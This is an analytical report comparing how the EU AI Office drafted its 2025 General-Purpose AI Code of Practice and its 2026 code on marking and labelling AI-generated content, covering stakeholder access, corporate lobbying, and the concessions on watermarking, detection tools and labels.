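# The EU's Code for Labelling AI-Generated Content Compared with Its 2025 General-Purpose AI Code

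## The two codes, and how the first was written (2024 to July 2025)

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Many of its duties are broad. For example, a company that provides a very capable model must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act does not list tests to run. A code of practice is meant to fill some of that gap with concrete steps that companies can choose to follow.

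The first of the two codes, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code), came out on 10 July 2025 and is for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The second, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the labelling Code), came out on 10 June 2026 and covers the images, sound, video and text that AI systems produce. The AI Office, the European Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, organised the drafting of both codes, and independent experts wrote them. Since the largest AI developers come under both codes, we can compare how they behaved over each, and ask whether the AI Office ran the second process differently after the complaints about the first.

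### What the codes cover and what a signature does

The GPAI Code is based on Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, pass information to businesses that build on it, and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. A provider is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Article 55 adds duties on risk assessment, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the companies covered by Article 55.

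The labelling Code rests on Article 50. Its first section covers marking, the machine-readable signals, such as signed metadata or an invisible watermark, that Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to put in their output. The second section covers labelling, the notices people can see or hear that Article 50(4) requires from deployers, the organisations and people who use AI systems professionally. Deployers must tell the public when they show a deepfake, and when they publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear and reach people by the time they first encounter the content. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act.

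Both codes are voluntary, but the duties beneath them are binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the law. *Article 53* requires a provider outside the code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses, and *Article 55* sets the same rule for models with systemic risk. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, where the authorities start by assuming that the company complies. A company gets that presumption only by following a harmonised European standard.

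Signing the labelling code mostly saves a company trouble. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, and it may count their adherence in their favour when it sets a fine. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and may have to carry out a "gap analysis", comparing their own measures with those in the code. A large company with its own compliance department can handle the extra work, but for a small one it could decide whether to sign.

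These benefits depend on an adequacy assessment, a finding that the code is a valid way to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, found the GPAI Code adequate on 1 August 2025. According to the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission issued its opinion on the labelling Code on 8 July 2026 and the Board issued its assessment on 9 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, has since changed the procedure so that the Commission makes a single assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The legislators also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which would have given it "general validity" throughout the Union. They reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission can still write its own common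 rules if a code proves inadequate.

Enforcement differs between the two sets of duties, though less for the big developers. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. The duties on models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, as the technology-law society SCL noted in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for marking by systems already on the market. National market surveillance authorities ordinarily supervise it, but the Digital Omnibus makes two large exceptions. The AI Office has exclusive competence over systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group (except AI in regulated products and a few other uses), and over systems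 that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. OpenAI therefore answers to the AI Office for ChatGPT under Article 50 as well, while a newspaper or advertising agency that uses ChatGPT answers to its national authority. The frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have much the same supervisor under both codes, so a difference in supervisor would be a poor explanation if a lab signed one and refused the other.

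### Three drafts and a missed deadline

Under Article 56, the GPAI Code had to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office was only half a year old when the Act entered into force. On 30 July 2024 it called for participants and opened a public consultation, which received almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, a meeting of all participants, on 30 September. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the meeting was held online and was open only to eligible stakeholders who had signed up by 25 August. To be eligible, companies had to have or plan operations in the EU, civil society groups had to be present there, and academics needed only relevant expertise.

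The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risk, with one covering how to identify and assess it, one how to reduce it by technical means, and one how a company should govern it internally. Thirteen unpaid independent experts led the groups as chairs and vice-chairs ("the chairs" from here on). Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only the drafters of the copyright rules were lawyers. A majority worked at institutions outside the EU.

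The chairs had an unusual amount of power, though the Act hardly mentions them. Unlike the committees that write European technical standards, they did not have to seek consensus and could adopt wording that most participants disliked. They also signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees, which makes it hard to establish who persuaded them of what.

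| Text | Date | Form | Written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures | Due 28 November; 354 received |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments and measures, with first examples of performance indicators | Due 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk | Due at the end of March |
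| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, each with its own authors | None |

In each round, the chairs published a draft, discussed it with the working groups and with providers, took written comments and rewrote it. They based the first draft on the consultation answers and one workshop with model providers, as the European Commission noted in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had two weeks to comment on it. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) also records meetings between 27 November and 11 December with the AI Board and its steering group on general-purpose AI, and with a working group of the European Parliament. The chairs published the second draft eight days later.

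The drafting then slowed. The AI Office had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February but published it on 11 March. The office had first expected to finish the code in April 2025, then in May. The statutory deadline of 2 May passed without a final text, and the AI Office told participants to expect one before August. The code appeared 23 days before the duties on models began to apply. Everyone involved had a reason to finish, because the Commission could impose common rules if there was no adequate code by 2 August.

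Article 56 lists the summary of training content, which every provider must publish, among the matters for a code, but this subject was dropped from the process along the way. The AI Office itself wrote the template for the summary and showed its preliminary ideas to the participants once, for written feedback. As a result, the template binds every provider, whether or not it signed the Code.

### Workshops for providers only

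Besides sitting in the working groups, model providers met the chairs directly at workshops that the AI Office held from October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that providers were given these meetings because they are the main addressees of the code. The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, by which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with the whole plenary.

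*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published at the end of April 2025 by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, found that other participants had less access than the model providers. It counted nearly 400 approved organisations. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees to the provider workshops. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance through a polling tool and voted on them, and roughly the top ten were answered. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group ARTICLE 19 told the investigators that there was no chat function and that participants could not unmute themselves. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, when the organisers said that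 only minor changes were still possible. The investigators' sources said that participants never received the promised minutes.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the charge, saying that no one had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same channels, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* for Euronews. His claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of workshops for only one group.

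The Act provides a better defence. Under Article 56(3) the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society, academia and other industry "may support the process". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also interprets the law as giving providers the leading role and everyone else a more limited one. The practical case is strong too, because only providers can sign the code and only they have to carry out its measures. They also know best how their models work and where a proposed test would fail. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act had not obliged the AI Office to include civil society at all. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers, which was true by headcount.

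The Code would be of little use if no providers signed it, and the providers knew this. That justified consulting them, but it also gave them leverage. One civil society representative told the investigators that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Meta's chief lobbyist had already said that the company would not sign without significant changes.

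### Lobbying over the drafts

Most of what is public about the companies' lobbying comes from the same investigation. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed insiders, several of them anonymously, and obtained confidential papers that companies had written against the second draft. In one, Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft complained in papers they sent to member states that the requirements went beyond the scope of the Act.

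The papers are better evidence than the interviews. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and some of the people they interviewed were parties to the dispute. The European Writers' Council confirms in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that two of its officers spoke to the investigators. The account quotes none of the chairs, and the Commission had not answered the groups' questions when the account was published. It also appeared more than two months before the final text, so it can support claims about the second and third drafts but nothing later.

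The most specific finding concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk, which providers of the most advanced models would have had to assess and mitigate. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move it to a list of optional risks, and the chairs did so in the third draft. A provider then had to consider it only where it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Van der Geest objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed their "great concern" in a letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen.

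On copyright, Google and Microsoft argued that the drafts would reverse the burden of proof. Here the chairs softened several commitments between the second and third drafts:

- Providers would have had to carry out copyright due diligence on datasets from third parties. In the third draft they had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them.
- A ban on copyright-infringing uses of the model became reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

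The companies asked for these changes, and the next draft contained them. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft worked from a common text, whether they wrote it together or took it from a trade association. It is plausible that the chairs made the changes because the companies asked, but this is an inference, and there are other explanations. The chairs could have demoted discrimination on legal grounds, since the phrase about high-impact capabilities comes from the Act's own definition of systemic risk, and the AI Office had inserted a note in the second draft pointing the drafters to that definition. The political mood had also shifted. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the Code in public, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The text would look the same whether the chairs were lobbied directly or pressured through the Commission.

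The companies also lobbied national governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warns that the second draft risked "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US government also applied pressure from late April 2025. Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission against the Code, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euronews that the letter had arrived. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. Bloomberg's report came six weeks after the third draft, so any effect the letter had was probably on the final text.

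Rightsholders pushed in the opposite direction and complained about the procedure as much as the substance. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Participants had to request speaking slots before they had seen the document under discussion. The council called the procedure rushed and "highly inappropriate" in a private complaint to Virkkunen. It also wanted providers to disclose training works title by title, because authors cannot enforce an opt-out without knowing whether a company used their book. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

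In early June, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took a further complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The complaint concerned three contractors that supported the AI Office: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS. As Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the campaigners said the Commission had not responded to their concerns.

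The commercial ties are well documented, but any effect on the Code is not. Insiders said the contractors mostly organised meetings and collected questions. The contractors also summarised written comments for the drafters, and a slanted summary could have influenced the text. The campaigners did not identify any passage that the contractors had altered. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

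The last accusation is the hardest to check. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (30 June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year, and Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit. Both were well placed to hear of such things, but they published no documents. The rules allowed bilateral meetings, since the chairs could meet any stakeholder who asked. Giving only some participants early access to the text would be more serious. The AI Office published no draft between 11 March and 10 July, so outsiders cannot trace which late changes came from whom.

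Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that the Commission had weakened its own bargaining position by treating the signatures of large US companies as the measure of success. They said this let the companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign, when the Commission could have given the Code general validity without their signatures. That was a fair point in June 2025, but the Commission has not had that option since the Digital Omnibus.

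The companies did not get all they wanted. On the day the Code was published, the technology lobby group CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". A day later, Google and Meta still said they needed to study the text before deciding whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. The members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the Act accepted the Code as a compromise that kept the core protections, and they too mentioned how intense the lobbying had been.

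## How the labelling Code was written (September 2025 to June 2026)

The AI Office opened the second process on 4 September 2025, eight weeks after the GPAI Code came out. Preparations had begun by April, when *Generative AI providers see first steps for EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex, reported that the Commission had commissioned at least one study, on techniques for marking AI-generated audio. Bertuzzi expected the Commission to copy the approach it was then using for general-purpose models, though the details would probably depend on how the first code turned out. The AI Office largely followed that approach, from the opening consultation to the successive drafts by independent experts.

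### Who took part

The European Commission's call, *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025), was open until 9 October. Applications could come from providers of generative AI systems, companies that make marking and detection tools, civil society organisations, academic experts and other organisations with relevant expertise. For deployers, the call named only associations, so a newspaper or an advertising agency would normally have had to rely on its trade body.

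The AI Office also invited European and international organisations that did not meet these criteria to join as observers. According to the European Commission, the AI Office invited both participants and observers to the plenaries, working groups and technical workshops, and both could send written comments on the drafts.

Each of the Code's two sections had its own working group. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on marking and detection, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. All three are computer scientists. Anja Bechmann, a media researcher, chaired the group on labelling. Her vice-chairs were Madalina Botan, from media and communication studies, and Giovanni De Gregorio, a lawyer. Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice* that this split in expertise was deliberate.

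Sources disagree on the size of the plenary. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Code give "over 187 participants", but *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, gives 187 as the number of written submissions to the public consultation. Anyone could answer the consultation without joining the drafting, so the two numbers are unlikely to match, and the Commission probably used the number of submissions by mistake. The Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) refers to "over 180 stakeholders", as does *The Code of Practice for the Transparency of GenAI Content* (2026), published by Católica Law at De Gregorio's university. *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* (2026), published by Pedreschi's university, the University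 of Pisa, gives more than 200, plus representatives of all 27 member states.

A range of about 180 to 200 fits all of this reasonably well, and the difference may depend on whether observers are counted. If these stakeholders are mostly organisations, we should compare them with the nearly 400 organisations approved for the GPAI Code, not with the nearly 1,000 people who attended its first plenary. The labelling Code's group would then be about half the size of the GPAI Code's.

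### From the first plenary to the final text

The AI Office held the kick-off plenary online on 5 November 2025. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that took part, recalls that participants met the chairs and heard the results of the consultation.

Three workshops followed on 17 and 18 November. The marking group discussed which techniques were feasible and how well they would work together. The labelling group debated exceptions for uses that deceive no one, and some participants worried about "information fatigue", where people see so many labels that they stop noticing them. A joint session covered how the duties of providers and deployers fit together and how they relate to other EU laws. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) includes minutes of all three meetings and a list of participants.

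The chairs published the first draft on 17 December, a month after the workshops. They called it "high-level and broad", partly because they had not had time to work out detailed proposals on every issue. They asked for help with outputs that are hard to mark, such as software code, very short texts and the speech of voice assistants. Comments were due on 23 January 2026.

During January the chairs also held five meetings and workshops. On 4 February representatives of the working groups reported on their progress to the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act. The second draft came out on 5 March, with comments due on 30 March. The chairs presented it to the member states that month, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026).

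A last round of meetings ran from 16 to 27 March. The marking group discussed benchmarks, compliance procedures and whether third parties should assess the marking. The labelling group discussed editorial control and a common EU label. Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act* reports that companies worried about cost and feasibility, while civil society groups and academics wanted stronger safeguards. According to Piracy Monitor's *EC AI Office*, smaller companies warned that large platforms could absorb the cost of complex watermarking and detection much more easily than they could.

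The Commission had referred to a "third and final draft", but participants had no chance to comment on it. The chairs had told them in March that the current round of feedback was the last. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026.

### What changed between the drafts

By the chairs' own account, the first draft went further than the law. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explain that they turned the elements "identified as going beyond the scope of the AI Act obligations" into voluntary measures. They do not list these elements, but some of the changes are easy to find by comparing the two drafts:

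- Where metadata and watermarks were not enough, the first draft required providers to log their systems' output or keep "fingerprints" of it, compact records that allow someone to recognise the content later. The second draft made this optional.
- Providers would have had to offer a signed certificate of origin for text and other content that cannot securely carry metadata. The second draft only encouraged them to.
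- Companies that supply models to other providers would have had to build marking into the model itself. This also became an encouragement.

For deployers, the chairs replaced categories that separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content with general requirements for the design and placement of labels (European Commission, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice*, 2026). Deployers could meet these requirements with their own labels or a free EU icon.

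Some changes made the Code more demanding. The second draft added a time stamp to the signed metadata. It also required images, audio and video to carry a second watermark that anyone could read and that would direct people to the provider's detection tool.

The final text explicitly distinguishes required measures from optional ones. In the section for providers, "will" introduces a measure that signatories must carry out, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce optional ones. The table of contents the European Commission published with the Code marks five of the 17 provider measures as optional. A company can therefore see before signing which measures the authorities will check.

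Participants had to comment on the measures without a settled interpretation of which systems and content the law covered, so it was harder to see whom the measures would apply to. From the first draft onwards, the chairs left the scope of key definitions and exceptions to guidelines that the Commission was writing in parallel. The Commission consulted the public on a draft of these guidelines but did not publish the final version until July 2026, after the Code was finished.

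### The two processes side by side

| | GPAI Code | Labelling Code |
|---|---|---|
| Call for participants to final text | 11 months | 9 months |
| First plenary to final text | 9 months | 7 months |
| Independent experts | 13 | 6 |
| Working groups | 4 | 2 |
| Participants | Nearly 400 approved organisations | About 180 to 200 stakeholders |
| Submissions to the first consultation | Almost 430 | 187 |
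| Drafts before the final text | 3 | 2 |
| Written comments on the first draft | 354 | From "hundreds of participants and observers" |
| Time to comment on each draft | 14, 27 and 19 days | 37 and 25 days |
| Workshops for providers only | Yes | None announced |
| Delay | Ten weeks past the legal deadline | None against the Commission's June target |
| Time between final text and first duties | 23 days | 53 days |

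The labelling Code's drafting process was smaller and faster than the GPAI Code's, but participants had 62 days in total to comment on its two drafts, compared with 60 days for the GPAI Code's three.

### Lessons from the first code

There is little on record to show that these differences came from experience with the GPAI Code. The chairs do not mention that code in their introductions to either draft. In the first, they call their process "unique", though it closely followed the earlier one. The Commission does not discuss lessons from the GPAI Code in its press release or its questions and answers either. The AI Office announced that it would keep essentially the same method. Bertuzzi's report of April 2025 comes closest to making the link, but it was a forecast made before the GPAI Code was finished.

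The labelling Code probably had fewer participants than the general-purpose AI Code because its narrower subject attracted less interest. Its opening consultation, which anyone could answer, also received fewer than half as many submissions. There is no sign that the AI Office set out to admit fewer organisations.

The labelling Code can be called on time only by the Commission's own timetable. The law set a deadline for the GPAI Code but none for the labelling Code, as the law firm Clifford Chance points out in *Making AI transparency work* (2026). In December 2025 the Commission planned a second draft by mid-March and a final text in June, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes first draft of Code of Practice*, and it kept to both dates. The subject probably helped more than the approach of 2 August 2026, when the duties began to apply. Most of the GPAI Code concerned systemic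 risk, which had few established methods, whereas metadata and watermarks were already in use. The drafters of the GPAI Code also faced a similar date, as well as a legal deadline, and still finished late. Planning two drafts instead of three must also have helped. The third draft was the one that was late in 2025, and the AI Office may have planned only two for that reason, though it has not said so.

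The drafters seem to have separated mandatory from optional measures in response to their own participants. Their first draft went beyond the Act, and they corrected this only after the comments and meetings of January 2026. The GPAI Code had already drawn the same criticism. In April 2025 an analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that its third draft exceeded the obligations in the Act, and companies had been making that complaint for months. If the drafters had absorbed this criticism, their own first draft would probably not have repeated the problem. The political climate also favoured the change. The EU institutions were then simplifying the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, and the Commission presented the second draft as reducing the compliance burden.

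The GPAI Code had also left questions of scope to guidelines. In its second draft, in December 2024, the AI Office had suggested that its guidelines might be a better place for questions about what systemic risk means. The Commission then published guidelines on the scope of the duties for general-purpose models eight days after the GPAI Code itself. The drafters of the labelling Code had this division of work from the start, whereas the GPAI Code's drafters had arrived at it halfway through. The later process seems to have built on the earlier one here, though this is inferred from the sequence of events and not from anyone's explanation.

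The change in access to the chairs addressed the loudest complaint about the first process. With the third draft of the GPAI Code, the European Commission (2025) was still offering model providers separate workshops. For the labelling Code, it announced only meetings open to all participants and observers. The change also has a legal explanation. Article 56 gives model providers a leading role in drawing up a code, but Article 50 does not, and half of the labelling Code is addressed to deployers. Access may still have been unequal, since the University of Pisa mentions "bilateral discussions" alongside the meetings and workshops without saying who took part in them.

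The publication of records is the change most likely to reflect a lesson from the first process. Critics of that process had complained about missing minutes and an undisclosed participant list, among other things. Someone also filed a request through the transparency website AsktheEU for lists of the organisations and researchers involved in each round. In the second process, the AI Office published minutes and a participant list on its website after the first workshops. Neither the narrower subject nor the legal calendar explains this change, and it closely matches the earlier complaints. It is reasonable to infer that the complaints had some effect, although the AI Office has not said so.

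The improvement had limits. The Commission's account of the last round of meetings is dated 22 May, eight weeks after they ended and less than three weeks before the final text. The published minutes cover group meetings but not private ones. The first process set a more useful precedent for private meetings. Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired its work on copyright, published the date, organisation and subject of each of his meetings in Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*.

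## Lobbying over the labelling drafts, and what the final text kept

Google's 29-page response to the second draft is the most detailed public record of what a large AI company wanted from the labelling Code. Every page is marked "Attorney-client privilege", but the paper is available in the German parliament's lobby register. Lobbyists use that register to publish papers they have sent to the parliament or the federal government, so Google presumably gave this one to German officials as well as to the chairs.

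Google supported the Code's aim and called the second draft an improvement on the first. It then listed 15 issues and proposed a change for each. It argued that many measures had no basis in the AI Act, were disproportionate, or prescribed technical details that would soon be out of date. Google warned that the Code risked becoming "an unattractive option for signatories", and mentioned more than a dozen times that companies might not sign.

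### Seven of Google's requests

Since the second draft, Google's paper and the final text are all public, we can follow single requests from one to the next.

| Google's request | Second draft (March 2026) | Final text (June 2026) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of marking | Two layers in general | Two layers for images, audio, video and document files; one for plain text and some closed products | Partly granted |
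| No publicly readable watermark | Required for images, audio and video | One of several options for interoperable detection | Granted |
| Free detection tools removed or made voluntary | Required, and run locally or hosted in the EU | Required, with no rule on hosting | Partly granted |
| Uniform wording for optional measures | Several terms, none defined | Two terms, both defined as voluntary | Granted |
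| No duty to build interoperable detection | Cooperation on a common interface and a shared repository | A solution of the company's choice by 2 February 2027 | Partly granted |
| Looser placement of visible labels | Separate rules for each type of content | Shorter common rules, with repeated labels in video | Partly granted |
| No duties on compliance processes, testing or training | Required | Required in a lighter form | Refused |

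By this count, the chairs granted two requests, partly granted four and refused one. The sorting involves some judgement. For example, the request on detection tools would count as refused if only its main demand mattered, because companies still have to provide the tools free of charge.

### Two layers of marking and the 200-token threshold

The two layers are signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata is information attached to a file, stating that an AI system generated or altered the content. A digital signature lets software check whether anyone has tampered with that statement, but a screenshot of the content does not include the metadata. The watermark is a faint pattern in the content, such as tiny changes to the pixels of an image. It should survive cropping and compression, but only a matching detector can read it.

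Google pointed out that Article 50(2) requires marking in "a machine-readable format", which a single technique can provide. The Act also requires the technique to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. Google accused the chairs of turning these four qualities into absolute standards. The chairs held that no single technique has all four, so the state of the art is a combination of techniques. Google's own paper lends this some support. In it, Google argued against the publicly readable watermark on the grounds that the invisible one should be a sufficient backup if someone strips the metadata, and the need for such a backup is the main reason for having two layers.

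The chairs kept the rule for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. They made an exception for plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, which needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. They made another for physical products that generate mainly instructive content in a closed environment, provided the content cannot leave it.

Companies may also switch to a single technique in future if they can prove that it performs at least as well. Google had complained that this test was unclear ("At least the same as what?"), and the final text does not really clarify it. In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues had required "independently verified benchmarks", but the final text makes the proof easier by allowing documented internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist.

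The second draft exempted "very short text" from watermarking without saying how short. The final text sets the limit at 200 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, or about 150 words of English. A text watermark usually nudges the model's choices between likely words into a statistical pattern, and a short text contains too few choices for the pattern to show. According to the European Commission's final text, current methods achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" from 200 tokens, and the threshold should fall as the methods improve.

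Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the marking group, has said the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers. Google's paper does not propose a figure, so the discussion must have taken place elsewhere, possibly in the working group. The providers know how well their watermarks work, so it made sense to ask them, but they also had an interest in the answer because a higher threshold exempts more of their output.

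### Detection tools

The second draft required providers to offer a free way to check content, because a watermark is of little use to the public if only its maker can read it. Google replied that the Act requires output to be "detectable" but does not require anyone to supply a detector. It also warned that someone with access to a detector can keep altering a marked image until the detector no longer recognises it.

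The chairs kept the duty and dealt with the security risk separately. Providers must follow good cybersecurity practice where open access could compromise the marking, and the Code encourages them to limit how many queries a user can send. For plain text, where detection is less reliable, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts such as journalists and researchers.

Google had more success with the changes it requested in case the duty stayed. The final text no longer requires companies to run the detector locally or host it in the EU, or to tell users how certain the result is. A company may retire a detector if it provides a replacement that works at least as well and still recognises older content. But users can still request a digitally signed report, and the text does not include Google's proposal to limit results to "Detected / Not Detected".

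Someone who finds a suspicious picture rarely knows which company's system made it, so they don't know which detector to try. The publicly readable watermark was meant to identify the right one. The second draft also required providers to help develop a common interface to all detectors and a shared repository of information about watermarks. Google wanted all of this deleted. It called the public watermark unproven at scale, and argued that closed, proprietary techniques are harder to attack and that sharing information about them could expose trade secrets.

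The chairs dropped these requirements but kept the goal. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of the following:

- a standard method for sending queries to the right detector
- a public "signpost" in the content, which does the same job as the public watermark
- a detector run by a consortium that any signatory can join
- another solution that works comparably well.

Companies have more choice than under the second draft, but they now also have a deadline, which the second draft did not set.

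### Labels, paperwork and optional measures

Google objected to the rules for deployers too. The second draft set a minimum contrast for labels and required them to be attached to the content and to travel with it where feasible. It also set different label timings for live video, long and short recordings, images and audio. Google argued that the Act requires disclosure only by the time of first exposure. It predicted that repeated labels would annoy viewers and push them towards content from people who don't comply.

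The final text has no contrast figure. It allows an overlay in place of an embedded label, as Google had suggested. It only encourages deployers to work with platforms to preserve labels as content spreads. A deepfake video still needs a label at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. The drafters justified this on the grounds that people join live streams midway and share clips. Films, satire and other creative works got the more flexible treatment that Google wanted, without separate rules for each format.

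Google was least successful with the duties on internal processes. It asked the chairs to delete or make optional seven mandatory measures on compliance documentation, testing, training, handling of feedback and cooperation with authorities. It argued that companies should be free to decide how they comply and should have to prove it only when challenged. The chairs kept all seven but trimmed them. For example, they replaced a "compliance framework" with a high-level description of a "compliance process" and dropped a requirement to model specific threats. Removing the measures would have been hard to reconcile with the code's purpose, since companies sign it to demonstrate compliance.

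The request for uniform wording was easier to meet. Google had complained that nobody could tell whether "encouraged", "recommended" and "optional supplementary" meant different things. The chairs met this with the definitions of "will", "encouraged" and "may" in the final text. (One stray "recommended" survives in the measure on provenance information.)

Google also wanted to delete several optional measures because it feared that regulators in other countries would treat them as expected practice, but the chairs kept them. The Code still encourages companies to build watermarking into their models, give deployers a way to add labels and join task forces. It also still lists forensic detection, which tries to recognise AI-generated content without any marking, although the drafters agreed with Google that the technique is not yet reliable enough.

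### How far the matches show influence

The chairs mostly gave way on technical details and kept the underlying duties. Google's lobbying could explain this, but so could an ordinary technical review. Bontcheva and colleagues had specifically asked participants for technical comments on marking, detection and interoperability, so they probably expected to revise those measures anyway. Other organisations also asked for some of the same changes.

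One match is less likely to be a coincidence. Under the second draft, companies that chose to keep logs or "fingerprints" of their output had to do so securely and protect privacy. Google worried that this made providers answerable for what their customers did, and asked for clarification that the commitment was "confined to their own design and implementation of the system". The European Commission's final text adds that the measure "is confined to the Signatory's own design and implementation of the AI system". The drafters very likely took this wording from Google, or from someone who submitted the same text. The change has little practical effect because the measure is optional. We have no similar evidence for the source of the larger concessions.

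### The software industry, small companies and civil society

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents makers of business software, including OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google. In February, BSA (2026) warned that the first draft risked going beyond the Act, and it called for an exemption for software code. Five days later, its policy director Hadrien Valembois said in a press release that the Code "should facilitate compliance with the AI Act, not expand it" (BSA, 2026).

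The second submission, by BSA (2026), is dated 7 April, eight days after the deadline for comments. BSA mainly asked for business-to-business, internal and industrial uses to be excluded. It reasoned that Article 50 protects people from deception, whereas companies that buy AI systems from one another are informed and have contracts. The chairs did not adopt a general exemption but made smaller allowances. Access to a detector can be limited to the people who will see the content, if safeguards stop the content from spreading further. A company that shows its staff a deepfake in training may put the notice in the user interface or the room instead of on the video.

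BSA gave a good technical reason for excluding software code. Programmers reformat and rewrite generated code, translate it into other programming languages and merge it with code written by people, all of which removes metadata and defeats watermarks. The final Code still contains no exemption for software code. The chairs had left questions of scope to the Commission's guidelines, so BSA was perhaps seeking the exemption in the wrong document.

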